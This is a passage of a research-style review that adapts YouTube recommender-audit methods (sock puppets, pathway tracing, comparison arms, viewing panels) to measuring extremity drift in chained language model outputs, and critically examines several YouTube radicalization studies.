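# Measuring gradual drift in chained language model outputs with recommender audit methods

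## Chained outputs, drift and the recommender audit

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a huge stock of videos, posts or products to show a person next. Critics have suspected for years that YouTube's recommender leads viewers toward political extremes one video at a time. YouTube keeps the code private, so researchers tested the suspicion from outside through audits, in which they ran fake accounts, followed the suggestions and recorded what came up.

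Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce similar sequences. A chatbot answers a question and proposes the next one. A research assistant built on a language model searches, reads, and searches again based on what it found. If each output is a little more extreme than the last, the sequence could end far from a mild starting question without any single answer looking alarming. The YouTube audits are an obvious place to look for methods to detect this drift.

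### How a chain arises

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. Beyond its training, it has only the context to work from. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, defines the context as all the text the model can see at one step: the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the output of any tools. The model reads this text and writes a continuation. When part of that continuation goes into the context of a later call, the calls form a chain, which is a sequence in which each output affects the next input. Each call is one step, which in practice usually means one conversational turn or one page visited.

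In the simplest version, the model receives only a fixed instruction, such as "rephrase this", and its own previous output at each step. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) call this a Markovian generation chain in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes it as a_{t+1} = F(a_t), where F puts the text a_t into a prompt and runs the model on it.

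Most products keep more than the last output. Kaplanski distinguishes an append rule, which adds each new turn to a growing transcript, from a replace rule, which keeps only the latest text. Real systems often use something in between, such as a rolling window or a running summary. The choice matters a good deal for drift because an inflammatory phrase from step 2 is still in the model's context at step 9 under an append rule, provided the transcript fits, but survives under a replace rule only if every output in between repeats it.

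Three kinds of loop matter here, each illustrated below with an invented example. All three examples start from the question of why food has become so expensive, and all are designed to go wrong. A real chain might stay level or turn milder.

In **self-suggestion**, the model proposes the next question or action, which then becomes the next input. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Baidu's assistant shows suggested queries as clickable items. A model generates them from the user's question, the answer, the conversation so far and a profile of the user. *From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at ByteDance that turns the conversation history into three suggestions. Its stated objective is to maximise the chance that the user clicks on one. ChatGPT also offers follow-ups,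 and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examines whether users take them up. In the food example, the first reply covers energy, wages and bad harvests, then offers to show which supermarkets raised their profits over the same period. The user says yes. The second reply lists the profits and offers to look into whether the companies coordinated their prices. The user says yes again, and the third reply is about secret price-fixing, which the user never raised.

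**Retrieval chaining** needs no user input between steps. *ITER* (2026) recounts that early systems joining a language model to a search engine typically searched once per question. Recent research agents write a series of sub-queries and examine the results as they go. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes such an agent as repeatedly deciding what to search for, which source to inspect and when to stop. Suppose the agent's first query is "causes of food price rises", and one result is an opinion column that uses the word "greedflation". The model puts that word into its second query. The results are mostly campaign sites, because campaigners are the people who use the word. One site alleges a cover-up, and the model uses its third query to search for evidence of it.

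In the third loop, **agentic browsing**, the model chooses which links or pages to open and carries forward what it read. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes the usual agent as a language model that interprets instructions and pages, a memory or scratchpad, and tools for clicking, typing and scrolling. In *BrowserAgent* (2025), the prompt at every step contains the user's objective, a simplified version of the current page, the open tabs, the model's previous actions and the information already found. With the food question, an agent might open a newspaper's explainer and note the main causes, then follow a link to a blog on supermarket profits and add to its notes that retailers are "hiding" their margins. The blog links to a forum thread about who really controls the food supply, and with the word "hiding" in its notes, the agent opens that too.

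The two agent loops look alike, but their options come from different sources. A search engine ranks the results that a searching agent sees, whereas a page's author chooses links for readers to follow.

### What a recommender audit does

YouTube says on its help pages that it suggests what to play next based mainly on the video being watched, and fills the homepage based mainly on the viewer's watch history. In both cases, the viewer's last choice affects the next recommendations, so auditors have to study the system from within this feedback loop.

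In an algorithm audit, researchers query an algorithm repeatedly and systematically, and infer from its outputs how it works inside. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) adopts this definition from Metaxa and colleagues. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés that differ only in whether the name suggests a white or a Black applicant. Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing online platforms in the same way. They doubted that reading the code would be a good substitute, because an algorithm and its data can together produce a harmful result even if no one could point to a line in the program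 that causes it.

Recommender audits replace the fake applicant with a **sock puppet**, an account or simulated user that researchers run to see what a system shows it. Sock puppets are cheap and controllable, but they involve deception because the researcher feeds a platform false data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) also cautions that they are at best a proxy for what real people do and experience.

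**Pathway tracing** means following recommendations step by step and recording where they lead. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, set out the standard procedure. The puppet first watches a training set of videos so that YouTube can infer the puppet's preferences. It then opens a seed video, and the recommendations beside that video form the first layer of a tree. Opening one of them reveals the next layer, and the process repeats. The whole tree is too large to map. Chandio and colleagues saw at least 40 recommendations per video, which makes about 10^16 paths at a depth of ten, and each path needs its own puppet because watching a video changes later recommendations. They followed five paths per tree. Because YouTube's stock of videos constantly changes, they also synchronized the puppets they meant to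 compare, so that these reached matching positions within seconds of each other.

A chatbot that offers three follow-ups per reply produces a smaller tree, with 59,049 paths at ten steps. But the model may word its reply and suggestions differently on a second run, so even a complete map of the tree would cover only one run.

**Exposure** is what a system shows a user, as distinct from what the user chooses, consumes or believes. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) distinguishes exposure (the content that appears on the screen) from engagement (what the user does in the browser) and from "follows" (visits to a page within a minute of being shown options on a platform). For a chatbot, exposure includes suggestions the user ignored. For a research agent, it may be only the final answer, because the user may never see the forum thread the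 agent read while producing it.

### Matching the two settings

A video in a recommender audit corresponds to an output in a language model loop, a recommendation to a suggested next input, and the watch history to the context or memory. These three parts take different forms in different loops.

| | YouTube | Self-suggestion | Retrieval chaining | Agentic browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item at each step | Video | Reply | Query, and any text written from the results | Choice of page, and notes on it |
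| On offer next | Recommended videos | Proposed questions | Further searches that the results prompt | Links on the page |
| Carried forward | Watch history | Conversation | Earlier queries and results | Notes, past actions, open tabs |
| Who picks | Viewer or puppet | User or puppet | Model | Model |

The match is imperfect, most plainly because YouTube selects from existing videos while a model writes something new each time, but it is close enough for the same notation to work for both.

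Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, treat a platform as an unknown rule that takes in an account's history and visible attributes and returns content, with some randomness. They treat the user as a second rule that takes in the content and returns an action. Chains can be split the same way. At step t, the model takes in the history h_t and produces an output x_t. A **behaviour policy** π, the rule by which a real, scripted or simulated user chooses, then picks the next action. For example, the policy might be to always accept the first suggestion, to accept at random, or to refuse anything that sounds conspiratorial. The output, the action and any result of the action are added to the history, which becomes h_{t+1}. *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching*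 (2026) describes a similar update for search agents, in which each action and the resulting observation are added to the record. In the two agent loops, the model chooses the action itself, so an auditor who wants to control π has to take that choice away from the model.

An extremity score s(x_t) is a number for how extreme an output is on a stated scale. For the food question the scale might run from 0, where prices rose for ordinary economic reasons, to 10, where a hidden group planned it. An auditor can score sources in the same way. **Drift** is a systematic change in such a property as the number of steps grows:

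drift at step t = E[s(x_t)] − E[s(x_1)]

E is the average over many runs of the chain with the same starting question, model and π. If the average is 1.2 at the first step and 3.0 at the eighth, drift at step 8 is 1.8 points. A negative value would mean the chains grew milder.

### What drift is not

A single chain that climbs from 1 to 6 may not be evidence of drift, because models choose their words partly at random and small early differences can grow. Similarly, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that two users with identical profiles and viewing would still not receive identical recommendations. An auditor therefore has to run the same chain again with nothing changed and measure how far apart the results are, a spread called the noise floor. Kaplanski uses a related term,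 "stochastic floor", for how often two undisturbed runs of one prompt end up in different places.

Drift also differs from a change of topic, but the literature uses the word for other quantities. Tacheny measures "local drift" by an output's similarity in meaning to the one before it, and "global drift" by its similarity to the start. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) defines "context drift" as a gradual departure from the user's goal, and measures it as the gap between a model's word probabilities and those of a reference model. These measures are useful, but none has a direction on a scale of extremity. A chain that wanders from food prices to growing tomatoes has moved a long way by Tacheny's measure, but perhaps not at all in s. A chain that restates one accusation slightly more strongly each time is drifting, even though it barely moves by Tacheny's measure.

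Topic can also distort the score. An accurate summary of a court ruling against a price-fixing cartel will contain words like "secret" and "conspiracy", so a crude scorer will mark it as extreme.

The value s(x_t) carries no information about the user's beliefs. For recommenders, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) distinguishes the "filter bubble", the limited selection that a system serves, from the "echo chamber", in which repeated exposure reinforces a user's interest. Either can happen without the other. For example, someone may read ten increasingly lurid replies about supermarkets and believe none of them. Finding out whether the replies changed a user's beliefs would require a study of people.

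### Who moved it?

If the average score rises by more than the noise floor on a valid scale, the rise could still have several causes. The model may have offered a stronger claim each time, whatever the user did. The user may have chosen the one dramatic suggestion over two dull ones at every step. In the agent loops, the sources could be responsible. If nearly everything on the web about "greedflation" comes from campaigners, even a neutral reader of search results will end up reading campaigners.

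Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that what people watch on YouTube depends on both their own preferences and the platform's design, which influence each other. They imagine two otherwise identical users, one who ignores every recommendation and one who clicks only on recommendations. If the first user's viewing is at least as biased as the second's, the recommendations did not cause the second user's bias, even though every biased video that user watched was recommended. An ordinary audit misses this because it leaves out the first user. The equivalent for chains is a comparison arm, a parallel run that differs in only one respect. The auditor can test the model's suggestions by keeping the starting question and replacing the suggestions with neutral ones, or test the user's part by keeping the model and changing π.

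The auditor's own choices can also produce the measured drift. The auditor chooses the starting question, writes the puppet's personality, decides that it will always say yes, and picks the scale. A puppet told to click on the most alarming option will produce a rising score on almost any system that offers alarming options. Audits of YouTube have reached contradictory conclusions, and Chandio and colleagues attribute part of the contradiction to choices of method.

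## Link crawls and scripted accounts on YouTube

A few weeks after the 2016 US presidential election, a former Google engineer named Guillaume Chaslot published an early link crawl of YouTube. He had collected recommendations on the eve of the vote, starting from searches for "Trump" and for "Clinton". According to The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022), he reported that more than 80% of the recommended videos favoured Trump, whichever name he searched for. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all popular election videos favoured Trump. If that share was also about 80%, the recommender added no further tilt towards him. Later auditors collected far more data, but several also lacked this baseline.

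### Comments and random walks

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) ran two analyses that are easy to confuse. One tracks people through the comments they left, and the other follows links.

Both rely on the same classification of channels, and each video takes its channel's label. The researchers chose three groups that critics had associated with radicalization. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. "Alt-lite" channels deny supporting white supremacy but often entertain its ideas. Alt-right channels promote goals such as a white ethnostate, and the study uses them to represent extreme content. Two of the researchers labelled most of the channels after watching at least five minutes of each, and agreed about 76% of the time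 before discussing the rest. The final set has 281 channels in the three groups, plus 68 media channels for comparison.

For the comment analysis, Ribeiro and colleagues took people who had commented only on the two milder groups in a given period and checked where they commented later. They started with about 1.25 million such people from 2017. Of those they could still track in 2018, about 12% commented on at least one alt-right video, compared with under 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the milder groups.

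This is good evidence that people moved, but not that YouTube's recommender caused it. The paper itself offers "little insight on why these radicalization pipelines exist". A viewer could have arrived through a search, a link from a friend or a guest appearance. For example, Joe Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Ribeiro and colleagues also did not report how many alt-right commenters later went back to milder channels, so a reader cannot tell a net shift toward the alt-right from a general mixing of audiences.

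Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, objected to any use of comments. They argued that few viewers comment, citing a Jordan Peterson video with 4.7 million views and only ten thousand comments, and that some commenters are trying to provoke rather than agree. Ribeiro and colleagues answer the second point fairly well, since they read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticised the video. To the first, they reply that alt-right videos attract unusually many comments per view, which makes the commenters worth studying. But that high comment rate also means that a count of commenters will overstate how much of YouTube's viewing is alt-right.

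The link analysis used recommendations that the researchers gathered between May and July 2019 without logging in. They collected 2,474,044 video recommendations, and 14,283 channel recommendations from channel pages. They turned each set into a map, with channels as points and recommendations as links. A simulated viewer started at a channel in one of the groups, with popular channels more likely to be chosen, and took five random steps, favouring links that YouTube had shown more often. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times for each starting group.

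| Start | Group reached within five steps | Through channel recommendations | Through video recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual Dark Web | Alt-lite | 25% | 7% |
| Alt-lite | Alt-right | 4% | 0.05% |
| Media | Intellectual Dark Web | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Media | Alt-lite | Just under 1% | 1.5% |

The dataset contains over two million recommendations, but the evidence for a route to the alt-right comes almost entirely from the 14,283 channel recommendations. When walks followed video recommendations, which are what most people mean by YouTube's algorithm, about one in 2,000 got from the alt-lite to the alt-right.

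More than three-quarters of the video recommendations pointed to channels outside the study, and the simulated viewer could not follow them. At that rate, fewer than one unrestricted random walk in a thousand would stay inside the study's channels for five steps. The video results therefore describe a very unusual viewer, and Ribeiro and colleagues say they give more weight to the channel results, where a walk could leave the study's channels and end.

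A deeper problem with a fixed map is that the simulated viewer has no history. Someone who has just watched four alt-lite videos gets the same next recommendation as someone who has watched none. An auditor of language models would make the same mistake by collecting answers to separate prompts and stitching them into paths afterwards, because the model would produce each answer without the earlier ones in its context.

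Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that personalization could give "a completely different picture". In a blog post about the paper, Ribeiro (2019) complained that some press coverage had treated one of the two findings as implying the other. He added that the paper does not rule out that the recommender is at fault either.

### A pull toward the mainstream

Ledwich and Zaitsev appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They studied about 800 political channels, most with more than ten thousand subscribers. They and a volunteer sorted the channels by majority vote, using 18 labels such as "Conspiracy", "Socialist" and "White Identitarian". Every day, a program collected the recommendations that YouTube showed to an anonymous visitor with no watch history.

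Only YouTube knows how often it shows each recommendation, so they estimated it. They assumed that every view of a video displays ten recommendations:

impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × A's views × 10

They then compared the flow in each direction. Although the paper does not point this out, the flows from A to B and from B to A would be equal if YouTube recommended videos purely in proportion to their existing views. A net flow toward B therefore means that B gets more than its popularity alone would bring, whereas Chaslot's 80% had no baseline of this kind.

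On balance, recommendations directed viewers toward mainstream and partisan news. Viewers of conspiracy channels received an estimated 5.5 million more impressions for "Partisan Right" channels than viewers of those channels received for conspiracy channels, and Fox News benefited most. Conspiracy and White Identitarian channels got almost no traffic from recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev found that YouTube often recommends channels from the category a viewer is already watching, as did 51% of the recommendations on centre-left mainstream channels. But they concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

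Critics responded within days. Tubefilter (2019) quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who pointed out that the study had no model of a user. "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization," he wrote. After a year working on the problem with his students, he had concluded that outside researchers had no good way to study it quantitatively. Kevin Roose, the New York Times reporter whose work Ledwich had attacked, argued that the evidence had to come from logged-in users with personalized recommendations and be collected over time. In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann considered the data valuable and rewrote the study's abstract to limit every claim to people new to YouTube.

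Ledwich and Zaitsev had named anonymity as their main limitation, but said they did not expect a drastic difference for logged-in users. They replied, according to Quartz, that measuring the recommendations was useful in itself. They also cited conspiracy theorists who had complained that YouTube was sending their viewers to Fox News. Tubefilter quotes Zaitsev as saying they did not really claim that YouTube deradicalizes people, only that it was a leap to say it radicalizes them. That is more defensible than the paper's description of the algorithm as working against extremists.

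The critics were right on the main point. Crawling without a watch history repeatedly measures the first step of a chain, so it can show what YouTube recommends to a new user but not how the recommendations change as a history builds up.

The problem with the 2019 crawls was their lack of a watch history, rather than the lack of a login itself. Tubefilter wrote that the algorithm could not possibly lead a logged-out user to increasingly radical content, but YouTube can also track a viewer through browser cookies. Chandio and colleagues later compared puppets that had real accounts with puppets that only kept their cookies, and found no significant difference in how popular, varied or similar in topic their recommendations were.

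The objection applies equally to Ribeiro and colleagues, as Tubefilter's *This Is Why Researchers Studying Radicalization On YouTube Need To Be Logged In* (2020) argued a month later. The two studies' measurements hardly conflict, and much of the famous contradiction is in the titles and the press coverage. Both found that in 2019 the recommendations beside a video rarely led a visitor without a watch history to white nationalist channels. Ribeiro and colleagues found a path to those channels through channel recommendations, which Ledwich and Zaitsev did not examine.

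### A hundred thousand trained puppets

The next step was to give the puppets a watch history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), a preprint by Haroon and colleagues, argued that untrained puppets probably understate radicalization because they never trigger YouTube's feedback loop. Real users do trigger it, but their own tastes are then hard to separate from the recommender's influence. A trained puppet avoids both problems because it has a watch history but no tastes of its own.

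The published version is *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues. They trained 100,000 puppets, each of which watched 30 seconds of 100 videos from one of five categories ranging from very left to very right. After training, each puppet recorded its homepage, opened a seed video and played whatever YouTube put next, for up to 20 steps.

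The puppets watched about 400,000 different videos, too many to score by hand, so Haroon and colleagues used Twitter. For each video, they found the people who had tweeted it and checked which well-known partisan accounts those people followed. With R as the number of right-wing accounts and L as the number of left-wing ones:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the people sharing a video follow 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, the video's slant is (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10), or +0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1. Videos at +0.6 or above count as very right, and those below −0.6 count as very left.

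Scoring each video separately improves on channel labels, because a channel's videos do not all share one ideology. But the score describes a video's audience rather than its content. A calm lecture on border policy could score close to +1 if only conservatives share it, while a flat-earth video with fans in both parties could score 0. Haroon and colleagues checked their scores against human-based methods, which supports using them to measure partisan lean, but they should not be read as a measure of extremity in the ordinary sense.

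Homepage recommendations tended to match a puppet's ideology, more often for very-right puppets than for very-left ones. The first video was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right puppets and very left 58.0% of the time for very-left puppets. Across the first eight videos, these figures fell to 48.0% and 33.6%, a wider gap. Centrist puppets got a right or very-right video in the top slot 44% of the time and a centrist one only 30% of the time. A small extra group of puppets that had watched equal amounts of very-left and very-right material also got homepages that leaned heavily right.

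Haroon and colleagues interpret this as a sign of right-wing bias in the algorithm. They may be right, but a recommender without political bias could produce the same pattern if YouTube had more engaging right-wing videos than left-wing ones at the time. The balanced puppets control for the viewer's history but not for the videos available.

For the question of drift, the homepage matters less than what happened along the trail. There, Haroon and colleagues report three measures.

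For very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos was 1.7 times its starting value at the first recommendation and about 1.3 times at the twentieth. The paper reports a 37% increase by the end of the trail, which is correct when measured from the start of the trail, but the share fell between the first recommendation and the twentieth. For very-left puppets, the rise was 5% at the first step, with little change after that.

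The average slant moved from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. With this many puppets, even such tiny shifts are statistically significant, but Haroon and colleagues consider them too small to matter much for democracy. The average includes only the videos in a puppet's own category, so for very-right puppets it cannot go below +0.6 whatever YouTube recommends. It measures whether the very-right videos became more partisan, but does not capture a shift in a puppet's recommendations from right to very right, which is closer to what people fear.

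The share of videos from "problematic" channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. Some of the decline is probably an artefact, because the auditors could recognise a smaller share of the channels at later steps. The channel lists covered 38% of the channels that came up at the first step but only 22% at the twentieth.

The third measure is the best evidence of escalation in the study, but it also depends on channel labels. Haroon and colleagues combined categories from Ribeiro and colleagues with others from Ledwich's lists. The combined list includes QAnon, but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web. Joe Rogan's main channel is the most viewed in that last group, so an interview with a comedian on that channel would count the same as a QAnon video.

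Haroon and colleagues also stress that 36.1% of the puppets met at least one problematic recommendation. This figure and the much lower 2.5% are compatible with no escalation. The puppets collected nearly 8 million recommendations along their trails, or about 80 each. If every recommendation had a 1% chance of being problematic, independently of the others, about 55% of puppets would have met at least one. The true figure is lower, presumably because problematic recommendations clustered in some of the trails. Similarly, a long enough chain of language model outputs will eventually contain an extreme one even if the rate never changes.

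Histories did change which videos the puppets saw, so the personalization objection was right in principle. But adding histories did not reveal the steep path that critics of the 2019 crawls expected. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, which also allowed for personalization, is less reassuring. It tested far-right material on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, and found that only YouTube promoted extreme content.

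### Nobody watches YouTube like this

Any audit that simulates viewing has a behaviour policy, a rule for choosing the next video, whether or not the auditor chose it deliberately. The simulated viewer of Ribeiro and colleagues picked links at random. The puppets of Haroon and colleagues always accepted the next video, as autoplay does. Ledwich and Zaitsev did not simulate viewing, so their study had no behaviour policy.

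Haroon and colleagues say their results show what would happen if users followed the recommendations, and they acknowledge that they have no data on what real users click. That is a fair defence of the study, but it does not justify citing the results as a description of ordinary viewing.

The choice of policy can even reverse the result. Chandio and colleagues describe a later simulation by Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, in which a viewer who blindly took the next recommendation got more and more niche content. When the viewer instead followed its own preferences, the same kind of system reduced the amount of niche content it consumed. A puppet that accepts everything is therefore not a neutral default, because it can't decline a recommendation, and declining may be most of what keeps real people away from material they dislike. A chatbot audit in which the simulated user always clicks the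 first suggested question would have the same flaw.

One alternative is to use real people and control only their clicks, as Brown and colleagues did in 2022 by assigning users rules for what to click. Because the watch histories are real, researchers don't have to worry that watching 30 seconds each of 100 political videos poorly imitates a person's history, although the clicking is still artificial.

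Also in 2022, Srba and colleagues studied how accounts leave misinformation bubbles as well as how they enter them. Most audits ignore how accounts leave, but a bubble is much less worrying if a viewer can reset the recommendations by watching a few different videos.

Some of the disagreement is about the phrase "rabbit hole". *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) criticizes fears about rabbit holes for relying on anecdotes and lacking a precise definition, so it sets explicit rules for what counts as one. The definition matters because an average cannot show whether rabbit holes occur. If the average share of problematic material rises from 1.2% to 2.5%, every scripted account may have seen slightly more of it, or a few may have seen a great deal while the rest saw none. Only the second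 pattern resembles a rabbit hole, and finding it requires looking at individual paths.

### How much depends on the set-up

Chandio and colleagues tested the audit methods themselves by changing one design choice at a time and measuring how much the recommendations changed.

Their method allows for the noise floor, which most earlier work had neglected. They ran several puppets with each set-up at the same time and compared them in two ways:

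effect = average difference between puppets with different set-ups − average difference between puppets with the same set-up

The second term is the noise floor.

They first compared the effects of the training history and the seed video. A niche history consisted of 32 little-watched videos from sources such as flat-earth and climate-sceptic forums on Reddit. A mainstream history covered the same topics through popular videos, such as debunkings of the flat earth. Each puppet then opened either a niche seed video with about 7,000 views or a mainstream one with nearly four million.

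The training videos and the seed video both affected how popular the recommended videos were, but the seed mattered more. Swapping all 32 training videos shifted the average by 0.84 or 1.82 million views beyond the noise floor, depending on which seed the puppet used. Swapping the seed video shifted it by 1.51 or 2.87 million. Chandio and colleagues call the stronger effect of the more recent video a recency bias, and conclude that auditors should tie every finding to the seed and training set they used.

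The study tested only one seed of each kind, so part of the effect may be specific to those two videos. It also measured popularity, variety of channels and topic, not extremity. Still, the finding is a problem for audits that train a puppet carefully but pick its seed without much thought. For language models, it suggests testing many starting questions before attributing where the chains end up to the model.

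Depth had a large effect of its own. YouTube's recommendations apparently become more obscure and more repetitive the further anyone follows them. Across all 96 recommendation trees, including those from puppets with entirely mainstream histories, the average recommended video had 13.7 million views at the first level and 6.0 million at the tenth. The variety of channels fell from 4.59 to 3.12 bits of entropy, equivalent to a drop from 24 equally common channels to about 9.

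Fringe political channels tend to be small, so an audit of extremity could find more of them at step ten simply because small channels of every kind are more common there. This may partly explain the increase in problematic channels that Haroon and colleagues found. A comparison arm of puppets that watch cooking videos could test this. If they drift toward obscure cooking channels at the same rate, politics is not driving the change.

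Chandio and colleagues also tested simpler ways to run an audit. Watching 10% of a video seemed to work as well as watching all of it, and loading a link seemed to work as well as clicking it. This is encouraging for auditors with limited resources, but each test compared only a few trees. When they compared watching half of each video with watching a quarter, the plausible range for the effect on popularity was −3.5 to +1.5 million views, so the test could have missed an effect as large as the smaller of the two seed effects.

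Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube leans right, while Ibrahim and colleagues concluded in 2023 that it leans left. Chandio and colleagues note that the two audits differed in how they maintained accounts, how much of each video they watched and which seeds they chose. In their own experiments, neither watch time nor using cookies instead of accounts made a detectable difference, so the choice of seeds is the first thing to check when explaining the contradiction.

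### The platform keeps changing

An auditor can't rerun a procedure on YouTube as it was in an earlier year. In January 2019, YouTube said it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Both 2019 crawls collected their recommendations after that announcement. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have promoted alt-right videos more widely before their data collection began.

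Ledwich and Zaitsev reported only how YouTube behaved at the time of their study, which weakens some of the conclusions that people drew from it. Their data cannot refute a viewer's account of what YouTube recommended years earlier, or show that its recommendations had improved. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) takes their result to suggest a decline in rabbit-hole effects, but showing a decline requires an earlier measurement.

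*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) tracked recommendations over time and found that conspiratorial ones had become less common overall. It cautions that this decline makes the problem neither "obsolete nor fictional", because people who already watch such videos can still get more of them. The Mozilla Foundation, a critic of YouTube, quotes a YouTube spokesman who said in 2021 that US views of this type of content from recommendations had fallen by over 70%. But views depend on what people click as well as on what YouTube shows them, and a percentage fall doesn't show how many views remain.

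An outside auditor can detect changes in YouTube's algorithm by measuring repeatedly. Haroon and colleagues set up a site for this purpose, which publishes daily recommendations for left, moderate and right puppets. A chatbot audit would also need to be repeated, since companies replace their models and the web pages that a search agent reads change.

Repetition would not supply what all of these designs lack, however, which is a matching viewer who ignores the recommendations.

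## Viewing records and bots with a comparison arm

Nobody can watch the same person use YouTube twice, once with recommendations and once without. Researchers have tried to approximate this comparison in two ways. Some recorded what real people watched and how they reached those videos. Others built sets of accounts that share a viewing history up to a point and then follow different rules.

### How people reach far-right videos

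Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. The data came from a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen, which logs the address of every page panel members open, and included 21.4 million video views. To find the political ones, the researchers merged the channel lists of Ribeiro and colleagues with those of Ledwich and Zaitsev. They sorted 974 channels into six groups, including an "anti-woke" group made up mostly of the Intellectual Dark Web and similar channels.

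About 0.05% of users watched mainly far-right channels. The number of these users fell slightly after a peak in late 2016, but the far-right share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%.

To see whether recommendations had brought people to these videos, the researchers checked which page each person had opened just before.

| Page before the video | Left | Centre | Anti-woke | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
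| Another YouTube video | 40% | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| YouTube homepage | 11% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Search | 10% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| Channel page | 3% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Outside website | 34% | 40% | 36% | 41% |

They concluded that people were roughly twice as likely to reach a far-right video from elsewhere as from another video. But this count treats the homepage as a non-recommender source, even though YouTube's algorithm also selects the videos shown there. With the homepage included, recommendations could account for up to 44% of far-right views, compared with 51% for left-wing channels and 41% for centrist ones. The true far-right share could be higher, because the method misses some recommendations when people have several tabs open. Even so, far-right videos did not depend unusually heavily on recommendations.

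A second test used the order of videos within a session, a stretch of viewing without long breaks. If the recommender were steering people to the far right, far-right videos should be more common towards the end. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start.

This test comes closest in the study to measuring drift, but it can only detect drift within a single session. About 80% of sessions consisted of one video. If a person watched one slightly more extreme video every evening for a year, the test would not detect it.

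Monthly records cover longer periods, but they are harder to interpret. Someone who mainly watched anti-woke channels had a 2% chance of mainly watching far-right ones the next month, while the chance of the reverse move was 6%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take such figures as evidence against the idea that anti-woke channels are a gateway to the far right. However, the two groups differ in size, and if the anti-woke group were three times as large as the far-right group, equal numbers would move in each direction.

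The researchers also found that people who mainly watched far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right news sites. This fits the idea that they already had these tastes before coming to YouTube, but a YouTube video could also have introduced some of them to Breitbart.

The study's main limitation is that Nielsen recorded what people opened, but not what YouTube recommended to them. A viewer who declined fifty extreme recommendations looks the same in these data as one who received none. However, most of the data come from before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019. The lack of escalation within sessions is therefore some evidence about the system that originally caused alarm, and experiments from the 2020s cannot provide such evidence.

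### What YouTube offered and what people took

For the published version of *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues persuaded 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension recorded the pages they visited and saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including its recommendations. The researchers could therefore compare what YouTube recommended with what people chose to watch, using some 8.3 million recommendations.

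YouTube rarely recommended "alternative" or extremist channels to people watching something else. (The alternative category largely overlaps with the anti-woke one.) But 48% of recommendations on alternative videos led to more alternative videos, and 41% of those on extremist videos led to more extremist ones.

On the pages of extremist videos, 54% of the recommendations offered led to alternative or extremist channels, compared with 74% of the recommendations people followed. A bot that clicked at random would therefore have watched milder videos than these people did, even with identical recommendations.

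Chen and colleagues defined a rabbit hole by adding conditions one at a time:

| The participant... | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| and moved to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| and did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| and did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

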